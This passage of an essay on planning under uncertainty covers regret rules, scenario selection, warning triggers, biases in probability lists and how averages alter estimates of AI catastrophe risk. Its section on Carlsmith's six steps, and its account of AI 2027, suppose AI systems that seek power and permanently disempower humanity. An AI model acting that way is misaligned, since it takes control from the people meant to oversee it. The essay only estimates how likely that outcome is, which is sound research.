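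Adding a plan can have the same effect. In the three-scenario case, if the agency could also pursue a treaty worth 15 on medium timelines and 0 on the others, the best possible result on medium timelines would rise from 6 to 15. The largest regret would then rise to 10 for Mixed and stay at 9 for Build, while the treaty's would be 10. The rule now ranks Build above Mixed because of a treaty that the agency will not pursue. Under expected value, a new option may rank first, but adding it never changes the order of the existing options.

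Counting cases also involves hidden weights. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that a measure of robustness is really a measure of probability, when planners under deep uncertainty are supposed to lack probabilities. Someone who prefers a plan because it succeeds in more of the simulated cases is treating those cases as about equally likely. Suppose a plan fails if an AI capability doubles in less than 6 months, and the plausible range is 4 to 12 months. If an analyst spreads the cases evenly over doubling times, the plan fails in 25% of them. If the analyst covers the same range but spreads the cases evenly over the number of doublings per year, from one to three, the plan fails in 50%.

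Studies of water planning have measured how much the choice of scenarios matters. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, used a standard model of a town that pollutes a lake. Changing the set of scenarios greatly changed the robustness scores of the town's options but had little effect on their ranking. They also describe an airport study in which the ranking did change. A fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range.

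Other water studies are less reassuring than the lake study. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) found that the ranking of water users by how well they could cope with shortages depended on how the scenarios were generated. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports that the most robust designs for a reservoir in Tanzania differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios. A planner should therefore repeat the comparison with a second set of scenarios before trusting the ranking.

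### Limits, searches and triggers

Researchers have several ways to keep the list of scenarios from determining the answer, such as limiting what counts as plausible. Robalino and Lempert required every case to match past data and did not let any technology spread faster than the fastest one on record. Limits like these would exclude many far-fetched additions, but they are harder to set for AI. There is little history to match, and a rule against anything faster than past technologies would exclude the scenarios that worry people most.

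A plausibility limit also either includes a scenario fully or excludes it. If the committee gives the fourth scenario a 2% chance and counts that as plausible, the minimax-regret rule favours Build as strongly as it would at 50%. With the 40%, 30% and 30% weights reduced to make room for that 2%, Build would average 5.3 and Mixed 6.0.

Scenario discovery makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary because they come from a repeatable search for cases where a plan fails, although the search still covers only the ranges and causes in the model. Analysts can also test a plan against many sets of probabilities, such as those of the three officials. If no official gives the fourth scenario a probability above 2%, it has little effect on the choice of plan.

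Another reply is that planners don't have to commit to one plan for good. Robalino and Lempert's carbon tax would rise each year but return to its starting level in a recession, and their subsidy would end once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed. Planning for such changes owes much to assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army after the Cold War. Planners using it list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false, identify which ones could prove false, choose warning signs to watch for, and prepare a response to each.

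The value of such a plan depends on how good the warning is. Suppose the agency starts with Build and switches to Sprint if it sees signs of short timelines. On short timelines, this plan is worth 8 with a timely warning and 1 without one. A false alarm cuts the payoff from 6 to 3 on medium timelines and from 10 to 4 on long ones. The probabilities of short, medium and long timelines are 40%, 30% and 30%, and false alarms occur in 20% of the medium and long cases.

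| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build, with no trigger | 5.2 |
| Mixed | 6.1 |
| Build, with a warning that comes in time in 80% of short cases | 6.9 |
| Build, with a warning that comes in time in 50% of short cases | 6.06 |

The adaptive plan is clearly the best if the agency gets a good warning. If the warning comes in time in only half of cases, the agency would do very slightly better with the Mixed plan.

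### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues use this approach to examine a common argument for planning around short timelines, that preparing too little for AI would be worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it does not arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for expert staff and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

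One argument against leaning too far towards short timelines is that poorly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, shut out open-source developers and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because they build up slowly and nobody can count the inventions that were never made. Another is that the case for precaution, which rests on one kind of mistake being much worse than the other, can justify almost any measure, since nearly any downside looks small beside a catastrophe.

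Instead of choosing a side, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines and by what should prompt action:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Government expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Now, whatever the timeline |
| Security and safety measures | When an AI system shows a dangerous ability, even before its release |
| Support for research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously |
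| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using programmes set up in advance |

The last row needs the early start because governments take years to pass laws and set up retraining or unemployment insurance. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if AI automates many kinds of office work at once, retraining may fail because workers may have no comparable jobs to move to.

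They suggest concrete signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. A threshold is hard to define in advance, and people dispute its importance when AI crosses it. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

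Officials could disagree, for example, about whether AI has already crossed the threshold for the software sign. Greenblatt has reported that AI systems can often complete massive software tasks if the results are easy to check, but *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. An automatic trigger would avoid this dispute but would also act on false alarms. Leaving the decision to officials would let them dismiss false alarms, at the risk that they also dismiss a real warning.

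Warning signs can also go out of date quickly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI still performed well below experts. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An agency that relied on this test would need a new one within the year.

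Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for AI the same way. They trust trends in computing power and investment more than any predicted date, partly because rewording a survey question can change the answer by ten years or more. They also want forecasters to estimate how the chance of an event would change under different policies, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular law would make it less likely.

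The investments that Sarma and colleagues recommend for any timeline are meant to pay off whether AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technical approach. But they accept that many of the preparations would not be ready in time if the company leaders who expect AI soonest are right. The plans are therefore robust only if the scenarios considered leave out the earliest dates. In case AI does arrive that early, they advise starting at once and favouring measures that governments can carry out quickly.

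### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, want governments to prepare for harm wherever it comes from. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, and a cheaper way to train models could defeat the controls.

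Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them effectively. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the transition was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and want governments to help protect them.

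They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and regardless of when AI reaches a given level of ability.

Suppose restricting access to a model would prevent 90% of attacks, but none once an equally capable model is free to download. Three independent defences that each stop half of all attacks would together stop 87.5%, and would still stop 75% if one of them failed completely. The restriction stops slightly more attacks while it works but far fewer once it fails, and the three defences also have the higher expected value if the restriction's chance of failing is more than about 3%. Governments can do both, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions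 may help in the short run by giving defenders time.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect partly on politics. A president can restrict a few companies by decree, but resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government finds difficult. A plan based on resilience is therefore less robust than it looks, because it could fail in any scenario where the government does not carry it out.

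There may also be an economic reason to invest in resilience. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* uses four scenarios with different costs from AI accidents, misuse and disruption. It argues that well-prepared countries could overtake those that developed AI first, because even a modest advantage in resilience could compound.

Resilience helps much less against some other risks. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples concern people who misuse AI, and most depend on society surviving the first attacks and learning from them. In Bostrom's timing models, a failed launch of superintelligence kills everyone, so recovery is impossible. Someone who gives that scenario a substantial probability also needs measures that prevent the launch or make it safer, even if resilience is the better choice in most other scenarios.

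### The reply from expected value

Defenders of expected value can accept most of these recommendations, but they object to the idea that planners have avoided probabilities. If medium timelines have a 30% chance, choosing Mixed over Sprint makes sense only if short timelines have a chance below 47.5%. Critics can dispute that number if an agency states it openly, but if the agency says only that Mixed is robust, the same judgement stays implicit in its list of scenarios.

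A planner can also use expected value without betting everything on one forecast. Someone with no idea which of the three officials has the right probabilities could give each a one-third chance of being right. The scenarios' average probabilities are then about 37%, 30% and 33%, and Mixed has the highest expected value, at 6.1 against 5.5 for Build and 5.2 for Sprint. A plan that does fairly well in every scenario tends to have a good average when the probabilities are spread out. Flexibility can also raise a plan's expected value, which is why the plan with a reliable warning scored 6.9.

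The two approaches lead to different choices when evidence favours one scenario. Suppose new results raise the chance of short timelines to 90%, with 5% for each of the others. Sprint is now worth 9.25 on average and Mixed 6.85. The minimax-regret rule still favours Mixed, because its choice can change only if evidence removes a scenario from the list or changes a payoff. An agency that followed the rule would therefore ignore most of the results of any timelines research it funded.

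Some advocates of preparing for many scenarios rely on expected value themselves. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the expertise and legal powers to act later. They don't want this strategy to depend on uncertain predictions about AI, but they argue that governments should spend almost without limit on it because even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation". For that to be true, a measure that works must be worth 20,000 times its cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. An estimate that large needs the same correction for error as any other.

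Philosophers have asked how to interpret Robust Decision Making. One possible reading is that it defines what makes a decision right. A defender of expected value would reject that reading but could still use the method to find better plans and expose bad assumptions. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* considers a city planning a flood wall, which could use the method to discover new designs as well as compare existing ones. An expected value calculation can only rank the plans that someone has thought of, and nobody would have included the plan with a trigger without first asking how Build could fail.

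The case for this method is strongest when several people must decide together. The official who expects long timelines has no reason to accept an average that includes a colleague's 50% chance of short ones. But that official may still agree to Mixed, because by their own estimate it gives up only 1.1 out of 7, and the committee may otherwise do nothing.

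## How the list of scenarios affects their weights

People have to estimate the weights used in an expected value calculation, and their estimates depend on how the list of scenarios divides up the future. Adding a far-fetched scenario to the list may therefore affect the other weights, even though expected value looks safer than a regret rule in this case because the new scenario gets only a small weight.

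### Equal shares for everything on the list

Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, imagine three students with identical tastes who want variety. Each buys 12 frozen dinners from a shop that sells chicken parmesan, beef ravioli and Szechwan beef. The first buys four of each dish. The second thinks in terms of cuisine and buys six Italian dinners and six Chinese ones, so six are Szechwan beef. The third thinks in terms of meat and buys six chicken dinners and six beef ones, so only three are Szechwan beef.

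People tend to divide probability in much the same way, starting with an equal share for each item on a list and then adjusting the shares too little for what they know. Psychologists call the result partition dependence, where a partition is a list that covers every possibility without overlap.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen tested this on members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to make decisions under uncertainty. They asked how many members the society would have in five years. Half of the participants saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above. The other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability assigned to more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, which reports the experiments, concludes that even top experts in the field have this bias.

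*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such an estimate as a mix of the person's real belief and an equal split. One way to write this is:

estimate = (1 − g) × belief + g × k / n

Here n is the number of items on the list, k is the number of items that make up the event, and g is the strength of the pull towards an equal split. In the society's case, an equal split gives 20% on the first list and 80% on the second. The two estimates differ by 15 points and the two equal splits by 60, so g is 15/60, or 25%. If both groups had the same underlying belief, it was about 9%, lower than either estimate.

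Fox and Clemen also asked business students where two stock indexes would end the year. The students rated their knowledge of the American NASDAQ index at 7 out of 10 and of the Jakarta index at 0. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each pair of medians.

| Event | Estimate when it is one item | Estimate when it is several items | Pull g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has over 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 25% |
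| NASDAQ ends at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 50% |
| Jakarta index ends at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 100% |

Knowledge of a subject weakens the tendency to weight the listed options equally, but the students who knew NASDAQ fairly well still doubled their estimate when the list changed. For the Jakarta index, the median answers exactly matched an equal split.

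The students had good reason to think that the ranges contained no information about either index, because they used the last digits of their own phone numbers to decide which index went with which list. Without that step, one might defend the students by saying that a list contains a hint, since someone who splits the values below 4,000 into three ranges presumably expects the index to end up there.

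The wording of a question can have the same effect without any list. When researchers asked Chicago undergraduates for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, it was 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated several parts of this research with 603 Americans and mostly got the same results. "Will advanced AI arrive in 2030?" likewise suggests two possibilities, while "In which year will advanced AI arrive?" suggests many.

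An effect of this size can change a decision. Suppose an official at the agency choosing between Sprint, Build and Mixed believes short timelines have a 25% chance, medium ones 30% and long ones 45%. The official fills in a form, and the pull towards an equal split is 25%, as it was for the decision analysts. One version of the form has a single line for each kind of timeline, while the other splits short timelines into four years, each with its own line.

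| | Short | Medium | Long | Build | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official's beliefs | 25% | 30% | 45% | 6.55 | 5.95 |
| Estimates on the form with three lines | 27.1% | 30.8% | 42.1% | 6.33 | 5.96 |
| Estimates on the form with six lines | 35.4% | 26.7% | 37.9% | 5.75 | 6.09 |

Build is the best option according to the official's beliefs and the estimates on the shorter form, but Mixed is the best according to the estimates on the longer form. Whoever designed the longer form may only have wanted more detail about the next few years.

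### Splitting one possibility into several

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event seems more likely when it is described in more detail, and less likely when its alternatives are.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain and estimated the chance of each possible diagnosis. Half saw a short list of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with appendicitis and two other diagnoses added. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the same possibilities, now split between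 the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis a 16% chance, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

The numbers can also fail to add up when different people estimate different scenarios. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and gave each of them one of four outcomes to judge:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
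|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

All four estimates were higher than the rates in the medical literature. When the researchers offered medical students only two outcomes, survival and death in hospital, the estimates added up to 99%.

AI forecasting has the same division of labour, with some researchers studying AI takeover, others misuse and others mass unemployment. A foundation that asks each group for the probability of its own scenario should expect the total to be too high. It could divide every estimate by the total, but that would cut a careful estimate by the same proportion as an inflated one. Professional experience may not help much either. *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports that experienced staff at large accounting firms judged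 a possibility more than twice as likely when researchers split it into four.

Researchers disagree about why splitting matters. One explanation is that a longer list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, but Fox and Clemen found that this cannot be the whole reason. They asked people to estimate the chance that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in that single description did not raise the estimate, but giving each school its own line did.

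Naming possibilities can still affect what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with fever and a headache, without asking them for a probability. When the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% would order the scan. When the notes also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% would. A government briefing that names five ways AI could go wrong and one way it could go well may therefore influence ministers even if it contains no numbers.

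### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than a vague one

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more likely, but people often judge that it does. In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. The average estimate was 0.14% for the first question and 0.47% for the second, although every future with both events is also a future with the suspension.

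The invasion gives the break in relations a plausible cause. People seem to judge the chance that both will happen by how naturally the first would lead to the second. The effect is strongest for causes that are believable but do not come to mind at once.

Stories about AI contain many such causes. Many readers would doubt the bare claim that AI will automate all research at a leading company by the end of 2027. The same outcome may seem more likely if the story adds that China has stolen the company's best model and that the company speeds up its work in response.

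A reader who learns from the story that a theft could speed up progress should raise their estimate that AI research will be automated by 2027. That estimate covers every route to automation, so it must stay at least as high as their estimate for the story with the theft.

### AI 2027 and its authors' forecasts

Many readers took AI 2027 as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the year was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, more than a year before publication. By the time the story came out, his median had moved to a later year, but nearly everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so they kept the original dates.

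The most likely year and the median can be far apart. In an essay for Forethought, Ord describes the forecast that Kokotajlo held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its peak was in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, the forecast was:

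| Presidential term | Chance that AI reaches this level |
|---|---|
| The current one | 28% |
| The next one | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The most likely scenario depends on how Kokotajlo divides the future. If he divides it into single years, the most likely scenario is arrival in 2028. If he divides it into presidential terms, it is arrival in the next term, after 2028. If he uses only two branches, this term and later, it is the later one, at 72%. The median is 2030 in every case, so it is a better summary than the most likely year, although it also doesn't show how wide the forecast is.

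Ord thinks this explains some of the public disagreement about timelines. People who worry about AI say it could transform the world within a few years. More conservative commentators reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Ord's forecast is consistent with both statements. The second statement compares a ten-year period with a much shorter one, so it does not show that the early years are safe to ignore.

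He also warns that most people interpret a named year as a deadline, and expects some of them to dismiss the authors if 2027 passes without a transformation. The authors' forecasts for automated AI research have since moved back to 2027. That makes the story's date more plausible than it was in early 2026, but the other details still need separate support.

In choosing those details, Lifland and his group tried to include some surprises, because a story that took the most likely event at every step would be too uneventful. He gives the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. Lifland now thinks the group should probably have included more surprises.

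On some questions, every specific answer was unlikely. The team had to choose what the AI systems in the story want, and Lifland recalls giving the version they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They also wrote two endings, partly to avoid seeming too sure of disaster. In one, the companies keep racing and everyone dies, and in the other, they slow down and humanity survives. But readers may give each ending about half the probability, even though the team thought the race was more likely and could not write a realistic slowdown that left much room for error.

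### Two questions about full automation

Surveys have a related problem, because two questions that sound alike can produce very different forecasts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines better than people at every task was 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

A job is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that are better at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say the second question also requires businesses to put the machines to use, which would explain some of the gap. But 69 years is a long time for businesses to take to adopt machines that are better than their staff at everything, so the researchers may have pictured something different when the question was about whole jobs.

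Someone with two branches, full automation before 2050 and full automation later or never, would give the first more than half the weight if they used the 2047 median and less than half if they used the other median. Both medians had also changed a lot since the previous year's survey, when they were 2060 and 2164.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate researchers argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios long before AI forecasters did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that governments need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and that other people would make up their own if the experts did not supply them.

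Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can do that for the future of a society, which also depends on what people choose. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would make the future look better understood than it was.

The experiments on lists support Schneider's prediction about users. People who receive 40 scenarios without weights will probably treat them as roughly equal, so the storyline with the most versions will get the most weight, whether or not its authors wanted that. But the same experiments give Grübler and Nakicenovic a reason to distrust probabilities from experts, which would have depended partly on how the panel had grouped the scenarios.

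The argument about human choice applies to some uses of a forecast more than others. A coastal city deciding how high to build a sea wall can treat the world's emissions as outside its control, so it needs probabilities for different levels of emissions. A large country deciding whether to cut its own emissions needs separate probabilities for the outcomes of each policy, as does a government weighing a treaty to slow AI.

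### Ways to limit the effect

Forecasters can add a catch-all branch for everything they have not listed, so that the probabilities add up to 100% even if the list is incomplete. But people tend to give the catch-all too little probability, as the Stanford doctors seem to have done. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break broad categories into parts and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A forecaster could likewise list several things that "something else" might include before estimating its probability. Giving each of them its own line and an equal share would overcorrect.

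A catch-all also has no obvious payoff, because nobody can say how well a plan would do in a future nobody has described. On the six-line form, Mixed beat Build by 0.34. If the official adds a catch-all with a 10% chance and reduces the other probabilities proportionally, Build beats Mixed if it scores more than 3.1 points higher in the unlisted futures. The official can still consider whether a gap that large is plausible. An institution with trained staff might well cope better with a surprise than a half-finished one.

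Using several lists shows how much the answer depends on the list, but averaging the results may not help. The decision analysts' two medians average 19.5%, while the first list alone gave 12%, which is closer to the 9% they seem to have believed. It is better to estimate the pull from the gap between the lists and then remove that pull, as in the calculation for the society. This requires two groups with similar beliefs and an equally strong pull on both lists. A small panel of AI experts who disagree widely may not meet either condition.

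People judge the probability of detailed stories better when they are asked to count cases than when they are asked for percentages. In one experiment, psychologists asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of respondents gave it the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. Forecasters could ask how many of 100 possible futures contain automated AI research by 2027, and how many of those also contain a stolen model. However, counting didn't eliminate the error in the experiment, and men in a health survey are much easier to picture than possible futures.

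With a continuous distribution, a forecaster does not have to choose branches in advance. Once Kokotajlo had drawn his curve, Ord could read off the chance for a year, a presidential term or a decade, and the results had to be consistent. To draw such a curve, a forecaster can separately estimate the chance that AI arrives by each of several dates. These are yes-or-no questions, so each answer is biased towards 50%, but subtracting one answer from another to get the chance for the period between two dates cancels most of that bias.

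Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that AI arrives by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 60% by 2040. If each answer is pulled 25% of the way toward 50%, the forecaster will give 35%, 50% and 57.5%.

| Arrival | Belief | Result from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 35% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 15% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 7.5% |
| After 2040 or never | 40% | 42.5% |

The two middle periods both shrink by a quarter, so their sizes relative to each other are right. The earliest and latest periods come out too large because each is bounded by only one date, with no second date to offset the pull. An error in the size of the period by 2030 matters most to a planner who thinks leverage is highest if AI arrives soon.

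A curve over dates also doesn't correct a flaw in the question. The researchers who gave 2047 for one kind of automation and 2116 for another could have drawn a smooth curve for each without closing the gap. Many scenarios differ in something other than a date, such as which country leads or whether people keep control of AI. These scenarios have no natural order from low to high, so forecasters still have to list them.

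## What averaging over uncertain parameters changes

Forecasters who agree on the steps that lead to a disaster may still be very unsure how likely each step is. They can replace each probability with a range and average the results. A 2022 essay did this with a well-known argument about AI and reported a much lower risk than most people in the field expected. Its readers disagreed about whether uncertainty should lower an estimate of risk, and much of the dispute depended on which kind of average to use.

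### Carlsmith's six steps

The argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that, by 2070, people will permanently lose power to AI systems they cannot control. He considers systems that outperform the best people at skills such as science and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He divides the scenario into steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

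| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
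| This is an existential catastrophe, which ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to over 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a current estimate. He also tried low and high values for every step, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

### Froolow's lower figure

Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) treats this uncertainty more systematically. Froolow, who has a background in health economics, posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the FTX exchange. The contest was for arguments that might change the fund's views on AI, and the fund would have regarded a risk below 3% as a major change.

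Froolow asked 42 people for the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps, modified to assume that advanced AI would be built and to set no deadline for the catastrophe. A computer then produced 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one person's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and at least 50% in about 5% of them.

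The headline figure was 1.6%. Multiplying together the group's average answers to the questions, without sampling, had given 18.7%, so accounting for uncertainty seemed to cut the risk more than tenfold. Froolow's explanation was that high and low answers do not cancel out when multiplied. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain to happen does not raise it.

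This explains well why most of the forecasts were low. But the 1.6% was a geometric mean of odds, calculated by multiplying the odds from all 5,000 forecasts, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) was 9.65%. When a commenter asked, Froolow also multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions and got almost the same figure, 9.74%, without any sampling.

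The 18.7% came from taking the geometric mean of odds for each question separately, which gives a lot of weight to people who are nearly certain that a step will happen. Switching to arithmetic means lowers the total to about 9.7%, and then taking the geometric mean of the products lowers it to 1.6%.

### Which average a decision needs

Suppose a disaster requires two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. There are four equally likely worlds:

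| First step | Second step | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The arithmetic mean of the four risks is 0.25. A planner who ignored the uncertainty and used the average probability of 0.5 for each step would also get 0.25. The median and the geometric mean are both 0.09, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.125.

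Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 1, and a precaution that prevents it would cause a loss of 0.2. The precaution is worthwhile if we use the arithmetic mean, but not if we use any of the other three averages. Imagine 400 planners facing this choice, with 100 in each world. Without the precaution, they should expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 disasters and a total loss of 100. Protecting all of them would reduce the total loss to 80. The arithmetic mean is the right average for this decision because a planner's expected loss in each world is proportional to the risk there.

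A commenter on Froolow's essay used the same reasoning to show that 1.6% could not be the overall risk. In 7.6% of the artificial forecasts, the risk was above 35%. Those forecasts alone contribute at least 2.7% (0.076 × 35%) to the overall risk.

The geometric mean can also give absurd results in extreme cases. If there is a 99% chance that disaster is certain and a 1% chance that it is impossible, the geometric mean of the risk is zero. Froolow had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before calculating the odds. Dropping the lowest answers to each question raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

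The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when combining several people's forecasts. Some of Froolow's critics thought it a good default for forecasters who are about equally well informed. *Average probabilities, not log odds* disagrees, using the example of two experts who give an event a 1% and a 10% chance. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, and the arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 5.5%. If one expert is right and the planner cannot tell which, 5.5% is correct. If both have considered the same evidence and made errors in judging it, 3.2% may be the more accurate forecast. One of Froolow's critics would therefore use the geometric mean to combine people's answers about each step, and the arithmetic mean to average over the planner's own remaining uncertainty.

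### Why the method worked for aliens

Froolow took the sampling method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why people see no sign of aliens in such a large galaxy. In its simplest example, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine probabilities. If each is 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 with intelligent life. The chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44.

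If each probability could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average number of stars with life is still 100. But the chance that the galaxy has no life rises to 21%, because a few low values are enough to make life extremely rare.

Uncertainty changes the answer here because Sandberg and colleagues estimate the chance that the number of civilizations is zero, which is a sharply curved function of the average number. The doubling-time example also involved a curved function. Froolow's product is already the probability of the disaster, so there is no further function to average over. The 21% is the arithmetic mean of the chance of an empty galaxy across all draws, and the corresponding figure in Froolow's model is 9.65%.

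### Steps that rise and fall together

Averaging over uncertain parameters can change the arithmetic mean if the parameters are correlated. For two uncertain probabilities X and Y:

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If the two steps in the earlier example always have the same probability, the risk is either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41. If one step is always likely when the other is unlikely, the risk is always 0.09. The geometric mean of the risk is 0.09 in every case, so it does not reflect the change in correlation that more than quadruples the expected loss.

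A forecaster can reach 0.41 by multiplying the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the forecaster is probably in the world where both steps are likely, so the chance of the second rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Multiplying 50% by 82% gives 41%.

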